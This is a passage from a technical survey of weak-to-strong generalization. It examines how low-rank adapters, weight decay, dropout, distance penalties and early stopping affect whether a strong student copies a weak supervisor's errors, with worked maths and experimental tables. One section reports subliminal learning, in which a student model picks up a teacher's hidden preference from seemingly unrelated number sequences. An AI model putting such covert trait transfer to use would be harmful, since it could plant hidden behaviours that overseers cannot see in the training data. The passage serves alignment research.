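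In the main experiments, Ma trained small pretrained image models for 40 epochs to sort photographs into 100 categories, using 5,000 examples with 20% of the labels changed at random. The table gives two of the models' average log loss on correctly labelled test images, where lower is better.

| Adapter rank | Weights trained, relative to full training | DeiT-Tiny loss | ViT-Tiny loss |
|---|---|---|---|
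| 1 | 0.7% | 1.571 | 1.537 |
| 64 (DeiT) or 96 (ViT), the worst ranks | 44% or 67% | 2.102 | 1.902 |
| 128 | 89% | 2.089 | 1.885 |
| 192 | 133% | 2.069 | 1.871 |
| 384 | 267% | 2.019 | 1.848 |
| 768 | 533% | 1.953 | 1.836 |
| Full training of the same matrices | 100% | 1.979 | 1.802 |

Rank 1 was clearly best for both models, and much better than full training. For DeiT-Tiny, the loss rose steeply as the adapter became able to fit the wrong labels. Training accuracy passed 99% between ranks 16 and 24, and the loss kept rising until rank 64, then began to fall.

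This late improvement is an example of double descent, in which test error peaks around the point where a model can just fit all its training labels and then falls as capacity grows further. Because performance worsens up to rank 64 and improves above it, someone who tested ranks on only one side of 64 could wrongly conclude that more capacity always hurts or always helps.

Counting parameters would not have predicted these results. DeiT-Tiny's classification head alone had 19,300 weights for 5,000 examples, but it could not fit the wrong labels because it had only 192 features to combine. At rank 24, the adapters added another 110,592 weights, or about 22 per label.

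Above rank 192, the adapter can already express any change to these matrices, so raising the rank further adds nothing to the student's hypothesis class, but it does affect which solutions in that class training tends to find. Ma showed this by freezing $A$ at rank 384 and training only $B$, which can still produce any change to $W$. DeiT-Tiny's test loss was 0.065 higher when $A$ stretched some directions five times as much as others than when $A$ stretched them all equally. The difference almost disappeared when the optimiser calculated its steps directly on the change to $W$.

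Rank 1 beat full training of the same matrices on three of four image models but lost on the fourth, DeiT-Small. Ma also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 5,000 AG News examples with 20% of the labels randomly flipped. Full training had a lower test loss than the adapter at every rank Ma measured, by 0.061 at rank 1. The Qwen result is the most relevant to strong students, and it does not support choosing a low rank even when the mistakes are random.

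One possible reason is that a tight limit also makes correct labels harder to learn from. Ma reports that Kim and colleagues (2024), who developed the CleaR method for training small adapters on noisy labels, found this effect.

Ma also trained DeiT-Tiny on labels from people who re-annotated the same photographs. Loss again rose with rank, and by more than it had with random flips. This suggests low rank can help with real human errors too. But about 40% of those labels are wrong, twice the share in the main experiment, so the larger rise may be due to the greater number of mistakes.

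Stopping training earlier gave much of the same protection as a low rank, so a low rank is less useful if training already ends before the student has memorised many mistakes. When Ma used correctly labelled images to choose the learning rate, weight decay and stopping point for each rank, the rise in DeiT-Tiny's loss from rank 1 to the peak shrank from 0.53 to 0.16. All the chosen students stopped training before fitting all their labels.

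### What the sample-size bounds say about weak labels

More general theory also favours a rank no higher than the task needs. Arunan J (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation*, considers a task whose correct update has rank $r^*$. For a student that minimises its training loss, the excess error behaves like

$$\begin{cases}\sum_{i>r}\sigma_i^2 & \text{if } r<r^*,\\[4pt] rd/n & \text{if } r\ge r^*,\end{cases}$$

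up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the $i$th direction in the correct update. Too low a rank leaves out part of the task, while too high a rank gives the student extra directions to fill with noise.

In a worked example with $d=512$, $n=10{,}000$ and $r^*=8$, the predicted error is 2.20 at rank 4, 0.41 at rank 8 and 3.28 at rank 64. However, excess rank does not always increase error. Arunan J also simulated an estimator that penalises the total strength of the directions in the update. On a task of rank 4, its error was the same at rank 32 as at rank 4, while the unpenalised estimator's error was more than five times as large.

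This simulation also helps resolve a conflict between two of the paper's theorems, which cannot both hold for ranks well above $r^*$. Under one theorem, the error of any estimator must grow with the adapter's rank, while the other describes an estimator whose error does not. The simulation's results match the second theorem, so the growth in error seems to come from the unpenalised method and not from adapters in general.

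Arunan J trained two small language models on 500 examples using adapters of eight different ranks, without adding any wrong labels. On film-review sentiment, DistilBERT did best at rank 8 and RoBERTa at rank 32. Both did much worse at rank 128, where RoBERTa's accuracy was 65%, down from 90% at rank 32. On a paraphrase task, the loss rose and fell across ranks with no clear trend.

The collapse at rank 128 may be partly due to the learning rate, which was the same for every rank. Feng and colleagues found that lower ranks needed higher learning rates when they scaled adapters in the same way. A rate that suits rank 8 may therefore be too high for rank 128.

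Other results concern the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's loss on its training data and on new data. In *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters*, Kratsios, Cheng and colleagues (2025) study adapters in which one of the two matrices is random and frozen. They prove that the gap is at most of order $\sqrt{r/N}$ for rank $r$ and $N$ training examples, apart from logarithmic factors. Raising the rank from 1 to 16 multiplies this upper bound by four.

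The measured generalisation gap does not always grow with adapter rank. It did in the small artificial networks tested in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2023), but *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025) reports that rank 16 typically gave Llama 3 8B the smallest generalisation error out of ranks 4, 16, 64 and 256.

A more basic problem for weak-to-strong generalization is that these bounds assume the labels on new examples come from the same source as the training labels. The gap can therefore be small even if the student copies all of its weak supervisor's mistakes.

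The assumption also affects the best rank in Arunan J's theorem. With weak labels, the "correct" update is whichever best reproduces the supervisor, and $r^*$ is the rank that update needs. Choosing that rank reduces the effect of random noise in the labels but also helps the student learn the supervisor's systematic mistakes efficiently.

### When a lower rank makes a student copy more

A tighter restriction can even strengthen an unwanted influence. Feng and colleagues studied subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's preference from seemingly unrelated data. They told a language model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 25,800 of those sequences, with no mention of cats.

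The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time with a rank-1 adapter. This preference weakened steadily as the adapter's rank rose from 1 to 256, and the trend was the same for all four animals tested.

Feng and colleagues suggest that restricting the student favours simple explanations of the training data. A general liking for cats may be a simple change to the student that makes all the teacher's sequences slightly more likely. A less restricted student can fit the individual sequences in other ways. With 500,000 sequences, memorising each one became less practical, and students acquired the preference at every rank and under full fine-tuning.

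If this explanation is right, a low rank could encourage the student to learn mistakes that follow a single rule, such as a supervisor's bias towards long answers.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about weak labels, because the teacher's preference was a hidden trait rather than a set of wrong answers. The teacher and student also started as the same model, whereas a weak supervisor and a strong student usually do not. Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different models.

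The 87% result also comes from using the learning rate that produced the strongest transfer at each rank, so it is closer to a worst case than to a typical result. More complicated traits may need a higher rank to transfer. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, transfer was strongest at ranks between 8 and 64.

### The rank sweep with weak labels

Burns and colleagues tested adapters without success, applying a low-rank update to every layer and varying the rank. They call the experiment preliminary and say it was not carefully tuned. They do not report which ranks they tried or how accurate each student was.

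The lack of tuning could matter. An earlier study of subliminal learning used one learning rate for all ranks and found that the effect peaked at a middle rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the peak disappeared and the effect was strongest at rank 1. A sweep can therefore misrepresent the effect of rank if some of the adapters are poorly trained. Burns and colleagues say that their unsuccessful methods might work with better tuning.

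Even so, there are good reasons to expect a small effect. Their students trained on the language datasets for only two epochs, with early stopping based on agreement with the weak labels. Ma's image models trained for 40 epochs, which gave them much more opportunity to memorise individual mistakes. Short training and early stopping may have left little memorisation for a low rank to prevent in the language students.

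In two epochs, a student sees each example only once or twice, so many of the mistakes it learns probably follow a pattern. A low-rank adapter is least likely to block mistakes of this kind.

Students trained with low-rank adapters can still show weak-to-strong generalization. EleutherAI trained students with rank-8 adapters, and they beat their supervisors on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. But the supervisors had rank-8 adapters too, and there were no fully fine-tuned students for comparison, so the results do not show that the restriction caused the improvement.

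Later researchers have also used adapters to train students on weak labels. In *Trust Functions* (2026), for example, students learned strategy games this way from 50,000 examples. LoRA reduces the computing resources such experiments need, so it is worth using even if it does not reduce copying.

A more informative test would train the same student on a real supervisor's labels and on randomly flipped labels of equal accuracy. It would tune the learning rate at each rank, include full fine-tuning, and train long enough for some students to memorise their labels. If low rank mainly prevents memorisation, it should help more with the random flips than with the supervisor's labels.

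## Do weight decay and other penalties help?

Theorists have identified several conditions under which penalizing large weights lets a student outperform its supervisor. But Burns and colleagues found no significant improvement when they strengthened weight decay or dropout in their students. The most likely explanation is that most of these conditions did not hold in their experiments.

### What a ridge penalty does to the supervisor's weights

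Let supervisor and student be linear models of the same independent features, each with variance 1. The correct weights form a vector $\beta$ of squared length 1. The supervisor's weights are $\beta+e$, where $e$ is at right angles to $\beta$ and has squared length 0.5, so the supervisor's average squared error is 0.5. With unlimited weak labels, a student without a penalty would copy these weights exactly. A ridge student instead minimises

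$$\|b-(\beta+e)\|^2+\lambda\|b\|^2,$$

which gives $b=(\beta+e)/(1+\lambda)$. Its error is

$$\frac{\lambda^2+0.5}{(1+\lambda)^2}.$$

The $\lambda^2$ comes from correct signal that the penalty removes, and the 0.5 from the supervisor's error, which the penalty also shrinks.

| Penalty λ | Error from lost signal | Error kept from the supervisor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
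| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.66 |

The best penalty is 0.5, which cuts the error by a third. Above 2, the student does worse than its supervisor.

The penalty lowers the student's squared error because the supervisor's answers are exaggerated. They have a variance of 1.5, while the correct answers have a variance of 1, so shrinking them brings them closer to the truth. But the penalty shrinks signal and error by the same factor, so no score changes sign. If a positive score means "yes" and a negative one "no", the student gives the same answers as its supervisor, with the same accuracy and a PGR of zero.

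The penalty can change yes-or-no answers only if it shrinks the weights on some features more than others, which happens when the features' variances differ. A ridge penalty multiplies the weight on a feature of variance $v$ by $v/(v+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=1$, this factor is 0.91 for a feature of variance 10 and 0.09 for a feature of variance 0.1.

Suppose only the high-variance feature matters, but the supervisor's weights on the two features are 1 and 10, so that both have equal influence on its score. If the features follow a bell curve, the supervisor is right 75% of the time. The penalty gives the useful feature ten times as much influence on the student's score as the other feature, so the student is right 97% of the time. If only the low-variance feature matters, the same penalty lowers accuracy from 75% to 53%.

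Ridge therefore helps a classifier when the correct answer depends on the features that vary most. It does little to stop the classifier from learning a supervisor's bias towards long prompts if length is one of those features.

### Making up for a badly tuned supervisor

Moniri and Hassani worked out when a ridge student can beat a ridge supervisor if all features have the same variance. Their supervisor learns from $n$ correct labels with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, using $d$ features, and the correct weights have a squared length of about 1. The best penalty for this supervisor is

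$$\lambda^*=\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n}.$$

The student can outperform the supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty was smaller than this value. Otherwise the supervisor's weights are already small enough, and shrinking them further removes more signal than error.

The supervisor in the worked example could have been trained without a penalty on 500 features and 1,500 labels with noise variance 1. Its best penalty would have been 1/3, which would have cut its error from 0.50 to 0.30. The best ridge student reaches only 0.33. Penalising the student makes up for most of the supervisor's poor tuning, but tuning the supervisor would have been better.

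The penalty that lets a student outperform its supervisor also depends on the number of weak labels. If there are more labels than features, any sufficiently small penalty works. If there are fewer, Moniri and Hassani show that the penalty must fall within a certain range, and that sometimes no penalty works.

The window exists because a student with too few labels starts at a disadvantage. Suppose it has 80% as many weak labels as features, and the supervisor's error is 0.6. Without a penalty, the labels determine only 80% of the directions, and the student gives the rest zero weight. It loses 20% of the signal and keeps 80% of the supervisor's error, so its own error is $0.2+0.8\times0.6=0.68$.

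A penalty helps only if it removes enough error to make up for this loss. In the limit of many features, the student beats its supervisor for penalties between about 0.08 and 0.75, with a lowest error of about 0.58. If the supervisor's error were 0.5, no penalty would let the student beat it.

This disadvantage depends on the features having equal variances. With unequal variances, a shortage of labels can itself help the student, as in the ridgeless regressions of Zeinalpour and Najafi.

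### A penalty that spares the right direction

A student can beat even a well-tuned supervisor if its penalty is heavier in some directions than in others. In weighted ridge regression, the penalty is $\lambda\|\Gamma^{-1}b\|^2$, where the matrix $\Gamma$ sets how heavily each direction is penalised. Moniri and Hassani choose a $\Gamma$ that barely penalises one direction and penalises all the others equally. They call the correlation between that direction and the correct weights $\zeta$.

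In the worked example, the student's lowest possible error is then

$$\frac{0.5\,(1-\zeta^2)}{0.5+(1-\zeta^2)}.$$

This is 0.33 when $\zeta=0$, as before. It falls to 0.26 at a correlation of 0.68, 0.15 at 0.89 and 0.04 at 0.98. The penalty now changes the balance between signal and error, so it can improve yes-or-no answers too.

Moniri and Hassani simulated a harder case, in which the supervisor already had its best penalty. With 500 features and 2,000 labels for each model, the student never beat its supervisor when the correlation $\zeta$ was small, but it did with some penalties when $\zeta$ was larger.

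Something other than the weak labels has to identify the useful direction, and Moniri and Hassani suggest pretraining. Weighted ridge is equivalent to ordinary ridge on input features stretched along the direction that weighted ridge penalizes less. If pretraining has stretched the features that matter for a task, plain weight decay on a linear head already penalizes them less. By the same reasoning, it also shrinks the supervisor's mistakes less if pretraining has made those prominent.

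### How fast the errors fall with more data

These results compare student and supervisor at a fixed amount of data. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, asked how quickly the errors fall as the supervisor gets more correct labels. Their models are networks whose hidden units have fixed random weights, so ridge regression trains only the output layer. The variance of the underlying directions falls off steadily, as does their importance for the correct answer.

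With $n$ correct labels, a model effectively learns about $n^z$ directions, where $z$ depends on its penalty, its number of features and its amount of data. Learning more directions lets in more noise, while learning fewer leaves out more of the correct answer. In one setting that their theory covers, with a very large number of features, these two sources of error are roughly

$$\text{noise: } n^{z-1}, \qquad \text{missing signal: } n^{-2z}.$$

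The best balance is at $z=\tfrac13$, where both fall as $n^{-2/3}$. A supervisor with almost no penalty has $z=1$ and learns about as many directions as it has labels, so more labels do not reduce the noise in its answers.

A student trained on this supervisor's answers can still reach the best rate if the penalty is suitable and the student has at least as many weak labels as the supervisor had correct ones. Ignoring constant factors, when the supervisor has 1,000 correct labels, the student learns 10 directions and has an error of 0.01. With a million correct labels, the student learns 100 directions and has an error of 0.0001. The supervisor's error is the same in both cases.

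The student's error can fall faster than the supervisor's only if the student effectively learns fewer directions than the supervisor does. When the supervisor's error comes mostly from noise, some choice of penalty and student size always makes the student's error fall faster. The conditions are much narrower when the supervisor's error comes mostly from signal it missed. For example, the student must then have more random features than the supervisor while still effectively learning fewer directions.

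If the supervisor is well tuned, no student can improve on its rate. Simulations by Wu and colleagues with 20,000 input dimensions agreed with the theory in all three cases. An ordinary ridge penalty on the student mostly makes up for a poorly chosen supervisor, as in the work of Moniri and Hassani.

### Early stopping in place of a penalty

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, found that a student can beat its supervisor without an explicit penalty. Their supervisor has unlimited correct labels and the best possible output weights, but few random hidden units. The student has far more units and can represent the supervisor's function, but it beats the supervisor if its training is stopped early.

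Gradient descent learns high-variance directions first. After training for time $t$, the student has learned a share

$$1-e^{-vt}$$

of the supervisor's weight on a direction of variance $v$. For variances of 10 and 0.1, the shares at $t=1$ are over 0.99 and about 0.10, an even sharper separation than the ridge penalty gave. At $t=100$, both are over 0.99 and the student is almost a copy.

The method works here because the correct answer lies in the high-variance directions. A supervisor with few units cannot isolate those directions, so its function also has components in many low-variance ones. The student learns the correct part before it learns those components.

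Medvedev and colleagues tested this with 16 to 256 hidden units in the supervisor and 16,384 in the student. The student's lowest error during training was about $1.18L^{1.85}$, where $L$ is the supervisor's squared error. For example, a supervisor error of 0.1 gives a student error of about 0.017. Students that trained to the end lost their whole advantage over the supervisor.

They also proved that the student's error is at least $\tfrac34L^2$, where $L$ is the supervisor's error and always answering zero gives an error of 1. For a supervisor with an error of 0.5, a more exact version of the bound gives a student error of at least 0.19. Training a chain of students on one another's answers lowers the bound only to $\tfrac14L^2$, so early stopping in these models cannot produce an accurate student when the supervisor has learned almost nothing.

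This is consistent with the finding that ridge students cannot beat a well-tuned supervisor. Moniri and Hassani gave every feature the same variance, so their ridge student did not favour any direction over another. In the models that Medvedev and colleagues use, the differences in variance bias the student towards the correct answer.

Yao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in a synthetic experiment. A well-pretrained student quickly overtook its supervisor, then slowly drifted back towards the supervisor's error. A poorly pretrained student never overtook it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against training for too long, based on experiments with language models and bounds on the student's error.

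### Why weight decay and dropout changed so little

Burns and colleagues say their tests of stronger weight decay and dropout were preliminary and not optimally tuned. They do not report which strengths they tried or how large any differences were. A better-chosen penalty might have done more, but for several reasons its effect would probably still be small.

One reason is that the weak supervisors were probably not overconfident. Burns and colleagues found that the weak labels were typically well calibrated, so about 80% of the answers a supervisor gave with 80% confidence were right. Scaling down calibrated answers makes them worse. Even where a supervisor was overconfident, the effect of scaling down its answers would not have shown up in PGR, because they calculated PGR from accuracy.

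Their students' training was already stopped early, based on agreement with the weak labels. Early stopping suppresses low-variance directions, which is also how a penalty could have helped. Neither would have suppressed errors in high-variance directions.

Weight decay is also a poor match for the ridge penalty in the theory when the whole model is trainable. It pulls the weights towards zero, which erases what the student learned in pretraining along with what it learned from the weak labels. In a short fine-tuning run, it may barely act at all. AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, multiplies each weight at every step by

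$$1-(\text{learning rate}\times\text{decay}).$$

Two passes through 13,000 examples in batches of 32 take about 810 steps. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1, weight decay shrinks the weights by less than 0.1% in total. A decay a hundred times stronger would shrink them by about 8%, but it would mostly shrink pretrained knowledge.

The useful strength of weight decay also varies widely between training set-ups. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) examines networks that start to generalise long after they have fitted their training data. The best weight decay was 0.001 for a simple network trained with stochastic gradient descent and 5.0 for a transformer trained with AdamW. Different learning rates account for a factor of 30 in this 5,000-fold difference, and the architectures differed too. Testing only a few settings around a default value could easily miss the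 useful range.

Even a well-chosen amount of weight decay may not make much difference to how a language model generalises. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) summarises research showing that weight decay improves image classification by perhaps one or two percentage points. In language models, that research finds that the amount of decay hardly changes the gap between training and validation loss, and that the main benefit is easier optimisation. This evidence concerns training in general, not learning from weak labels.

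Dropout has a different limitation, which a linear model makes easy to see. Suppose training randomly switches off a share $q$ of the features and scales up the others to compensate. On average, this adds a cost of

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\,v\,b^2$$

for a weight $b$ on a feature of variance $v$. Unlike ridge, the cost grows with the variance. If the features are independent and weak labels are unlimited, the student ends up with $1-q$ times each of the supervisor's weights, whatever the variances are. Dropout therefore changes none of its yes-or-no answers.

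Dropout can do more when data are scarce, or when features overlap and it spreads the weight across them. In a deep network, it also affects how the internal features develop. But the linear case gives no reason to expect dropout to remove a supervisor's mistakes.

### Staying close to the pretrained model

A penalty can pull the student towards its pretrained weights instead of towards zero. If $\theta_0$ denotes the pretrained weights and $\theta$ the current ones, the cost is

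$$\lambda\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2.$$

In the linear example, the student then ends up at a weighted average of the supervisor and the pretrained model:

$$b=\frac{(\beta+e)+\lambda\theta_0}{1+\lambda}.$$

Suppose the pretrained model already does the task, with an error of 0.5 that is unrelated to the supervisor's. At $\lambda=1$, the student's error is 0.25, half that of either model. Its yes-or-no accuracy is 85%, compared with 80% for either model, because averaging the two models reduces their separate errors and keeps the signal they share. If the pretrained model makes the same errors as the supervisor, averaging does not reduce them.

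Weight decay on a low-rank adapter works in much the same way, since an adapter update of zero leaves the pretrained model unchanged. *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks* (2021) describes two other variants. One penalises changes in the model's internal features, and the other sets a maximum distance the weights can move. The paper also notes that researchers had done relatively little work on fine-tuning with wrong labels.

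Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, penalised the distance from a network's initial weights. In very wide networks, this is equivalent to ridge regression on a fixed set of features. They proved that the trained network can do well on correct labels even if some of its training labels were flipped at random. On two image datasets, the penalty did about as well as early stopping or better, and with it accuracy kept rising almost throughout training.

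They also showed that an apparently unrelated method gives the same result in very wide networks. This method assigns each training example its own adjustable number, which can absorb the difference between the network's answer and the label. They discard these numbers after training.

The adjustable numbers can absorb isolated wrong labels with little penalty, but when a mistake follows a pattern, one change to the network can replace thousands of those numbers. A distance penalty therefore has the same weakness against systematic errors as other limits on capacity. The networks in these experiments also started from random weights, so staying close to them preserved no knowledge.

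Ju, Li and Zhang (2022) tested a setting closer to weak-to-strong training in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees*. They fine-tuned pretrained models on six image tasks labelled by automatic rules, which are likely to make systematic mistakes. If a training step leaves a layer more than a set distance from its pretrained weights, their method moves the layer back to that distance. This improved accuracy by an average of 3.26% over existing fine-tuning methods.

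That gain may not come from the distance limit, because the method also corrects the loss for label errors. If 20% of yes-or-no labels are wrong, the corrected loss for a "yes" label is 1.33 times the loss for "yes" minus 0.33 times the loss for "no". On average over random mistakes, this equals the loss on the correct label. The correction requires knowing how often each class is mistaken for each of the others, and the accompanying theory assumes that mistakes depend only on the true class, which does not hold for errors on long prompts.

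A more direct test would train a language model on a weaker model's labels with only the distance penalty. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Ju and colleagues did this.

### Penalties as prior beliefs

A penalty also has a Bayesian interpretation, which helps explain when it can add anything to the supervisor's labels. Suppose the student treats each weak label as its own correct answer plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Before seeing any labels, it expects each weight to lie near $\theta_0$, with variance $\tau^2$. Its most probable weights are then the ones that minimise

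$$\sum_i (w_i-f(x_i))^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2,$$

where $w_i$ is the weak label for input $x_i$ and $f$ is the student's function. Ordinary ridge sets $\theta_0$ to zero, and a distance penalty sets it to the pretrained weights.

This explains the threshold that Moniri and Hassani found. Their $d$ correct weights have a total squared length of about 1, so each has a variance of $1/d$. Dividing the penalty by the number of labels then gives $\sigma^2d/n$, the best penalty for the supervisor. A supervisor that uses this penalty has already combined its labels with the right prior, so a student with the same prior and only the supervisor's answers has no new information to add. A weighted penalty or a distance penalty, however, can add knowledge from pretraining.

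A prior that favors the truth, as in EleutherAI's Bayesian account, protects the student only temporarily, because the penalty in the formula stays fixed while the sum grows with each weak label.

In practice, people often add a fixed penalty to the average loss instead, as in the worked example at the start of this section. The penalty then keeps its influence no matter how many labels there are. To avoid becoming a human simulator, a student would need a cap on the labels' total weight. This penalty is one way to impose that cap, but it also limits how much the student can learn from correct labels. Choosing the right strength for the penalty without correct answers is a separate problem.

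EleutherAI tried to rely more on the student's priors by using ridge-penalised probes and by retraining students, but neither method brought a reliable gain. It would expect a student retrained over many rounds to converge on whatever function is most prominent in it, whether or not that function is correct. It also suggests that ordinary training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks.

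The regulariser that clearly helped Burns and colleagues acts on the student's answers instead of its weights. Their confidence loss replaces each weak label with a weighted average of that label and the student's current answer, after rounding the student's answer to yes or no. For the largest students, the weight on the student's answer rises gradually to 75% early in training. If the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student leans towards "yes", the new target is $0.25\times0.3+0.75\times1=0.825$. This loss can push the student firmly to the opposite answer from the supervisor's, whereas ridge shrinks the supervisor's answers towards zero.

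Other penalties on answers did less well. Burns and colleagues penalised students for changing their answer when a question was rephrased, but this brought no improvement on the datasets they tested. The penalty resembles the condition in Lang and colleagues' theory that a student should treat paraphrases alike.

EleutherAI's results for the confidence loss are also weaker. The confidence loss beat the standard loss on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). EleutherAI's student was much smaller than GPT-4, and Burns and colleagues had found large gains mainly when the student was far larger than its supervisor.

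## How much of the student's ability is lost?

A restricted student can fall short of the strong ceiling for two reasons. The restriction may keep it from learning the whole task even from correct labels, and the student may learn mistakes from the weak labels. A student limited to a linear head often loses a good deal of ability even when all the labels are correct. A student trained with low-rank adapters usually loses little on classification tasks, but can lose more when it has to learn something new.

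Training the same restricted student on correct labels separates the two causes. Call the accuracy it then reaches the restricted ceiling, $C_R$. Let $C$ be the ordinary strong ceiling, which comes from full fine-tuning on correct labels, and let $S$ be the restricted student's accuracy after training on weak labels. Then

$$C-S=(C-C_R)+(C_R-S).$$

The difference $C-C_R$ is the accuracy the student loses because of the restriction, and $C_R-S$ is the accuracy it loses because of the weak supervisor's labels. For full fine-tuning, $C-C_R$ is zero by definition. The difference $C_R-S$ includes copied mistakes and any accuracy lost because wrong labels carry less information about the task.

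In the language experiments of Burns and colleagues, full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%, while training only a linear head on frozen features reached 72%. Limiting the student to a linear head therefore lowered its score by 10 points, even with correct labels.

### How a restricted ceiling changes PGR

If $W$ is the supervisor's accuracy, a restricted student's PGRs against the full and restricted ceilings are related by

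$$\frac{S-W}{C-W}=\frac{S-W}{C_R-W}\times\frac{C_R-W}{C-W}.$$

Suppose a supervisor is 65% accurate, and a probe trained on its labels copies none of its errors and therefore reaches the probe's own ceiling of 72%. The probe's PGR is 100% against that ceiling but only 41% against the full ceiling of 82%. A fully trainable student that recovers half of the gap between 65% and 82% reaches 73.5%. If each is scored against its own ceiling, the probe's PGR is twice the full student's, although the probe is 1.5 points less accurate.

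The distortion grows as the restriction tightens, because the restricted ceiling moves closer to the supervisor's score and can even fall below it. If the supervisor scores 65%, the restricted ceiling is 63% and the student scores 62%, PGR against the restricted ceiling is −3 divided by −2, or 150%, even though the student's score is the lowest of the three.

EleutherAI trained both its students and its ceiling models with rank-8 adapters, so its PGRs compare one restricted student with another. EleutherAI suggested that ordinary training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows, but this applies only to knowledge that a rank-8 adapter can draw out.

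Changing the ceiling to match the method is sometimes reasonable. In reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of conversations and candidate answers, ignoring which answers people had preferred. This step also helped models that learned from correct labels, so the team applied it to the ceiling model too. The higher ceiling made the test harder, but the step still raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Matching the ceiling to a restriction makes the test easier, so a comparison between restricted and unrestricted students needs the full ceiling.

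### When a perfect probe would win

In the example, the full student recovers half of the gap between a supervisor of accuracy $W$ and the full ceiling, so it reaches $(W+82)/2$. A probe that copies no errors reaches 72% whatever the supervisor's accuracy. The probe therefore wins only if the supervisor is less than 62% accurate. The result depends heavily on how much of the gap the full student recovers:

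| Supervisor (%) | Probe that copies no errors (%) | Full student, PGR 25% (%) | Full student, PGR 50% (%) | Full student, PGR 80% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 72 | 61.8 | 68.5 | 76.6 |
| 60 | 72 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 77.6 |
| 62 | 72 | 67.0 | 72.0 | 78.0 |
| 65 | 72 | 69.3 | 73.5 | 78.6 |
| 70 | 72 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 79.6 |

At a PGR of 25%, the full student and the probe perform equally well when the supervisor is about 69% accurate. At a PGR of 80%, the full student beats the probe with any supervisor that does better than guessing.

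More generally, let the probe recover a share $q$ of the gap to its own ceiling, and the full student a share $p$ of the gap to the full ceiling. The probe wins if

$$q\,(C_R-W)>p\,(C-W).$$

If the supervisor is 55% accurate and the full student recovers half of the gap between that accuracy and its own ceiling, the probe must recover at least 79% of its own gap to match the full student. With a 65% accurate supervisor, the probe would have to recover 121%, which is impossible if it can at best match its ceiling.

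The example assumes a 10-point loss from limited capacity, which is an average for one layer and some of the language tasks. The loss could be very different for another layer or task. The example also assumes that the probe copies none of the supervisor's errors, which is a best case, since the real probe trained on weak labels scored below 72%.

The example also works against the probe by assuming that the full student's PGR is 50% for every supervisor. Burns and colleagues found that PGR on the language tasks fell as the supervisor got smaller, and with very weak supervisors it was sometimes only a little above 20%. If the full student's PGR were 20%, a perfect probe would beat it with any supervisor below 69.5%. Restricting the student can therefore help most when the supervisor is poor and an unrestricted student would copy it closely.

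### What adapters cost on correct labels

Many researchers have compared low-rank adapters with full fine-tuning on correct labels, which directly measures how much ability a student loses when its capacity is limited. In an influential early comparison, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained the language model Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, using either continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary text or instruction tuning on questions with answers. The table gives the best scores on tests of programming and grade-school mathematics.

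| Training | Rank-256 adapter (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Code, instruction tuning | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 63.4 | 64.2 |

The rank-256 adapter nearly matched full fine-tuning on instruction data but fell behind on continued pretraining. Rank 256 is a loose restriction, though. In code instruction tuning, a rank-16 adapter scored only 35.8% after four passes through the data. Lowering the rank to prevent copying may cause a loss of ability that the best adapter avoids.

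Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) examines when low-rank adapters learn as well as full fine-tuning. It tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models, searching for the best learning rate in each case. Adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets. Those with low rank kept pace at first, then learned more slowly once they ran out of capacity. Adapting every layer also mattered. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers, even with about the same number of trainable parameters. Large batches hurt adapters more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not fix this.

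The learning rate can account for all of the ability that a student appears to lose when its capacity is limited. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 400 million parameters to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, a task similar in form to the yes-or-no tasks in weak-to-strong experiments. At conventional learning rates, one model averaged 84.6% with full fine-tuning and 82.6% with a rank-16 adapter, over 15 runs each.

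They then searched for the best learning rate for each method. On validation data, the adapter scored 3.4 points lower at its conventional rate than at its best rate, while full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 points lower. In new runs at the best rates, the adapter scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, a difference within the two-point margin they had set in advance.

Alderete and colleagues also removed the deficit in a second model, this time by changing the training targets. Without retuned learning rates, the adapter trailed full fine-tuning by 2 to 3 points. When they trained it to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict, its accuracy rose by 4 points and it matched full fine-tuning. Training it to write a sentence of the same length with no content did not help. The rank stayed at 16 throughout, so better training targets made up for what had looked like a lack of capacity.

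### Where full fine-tuning did better

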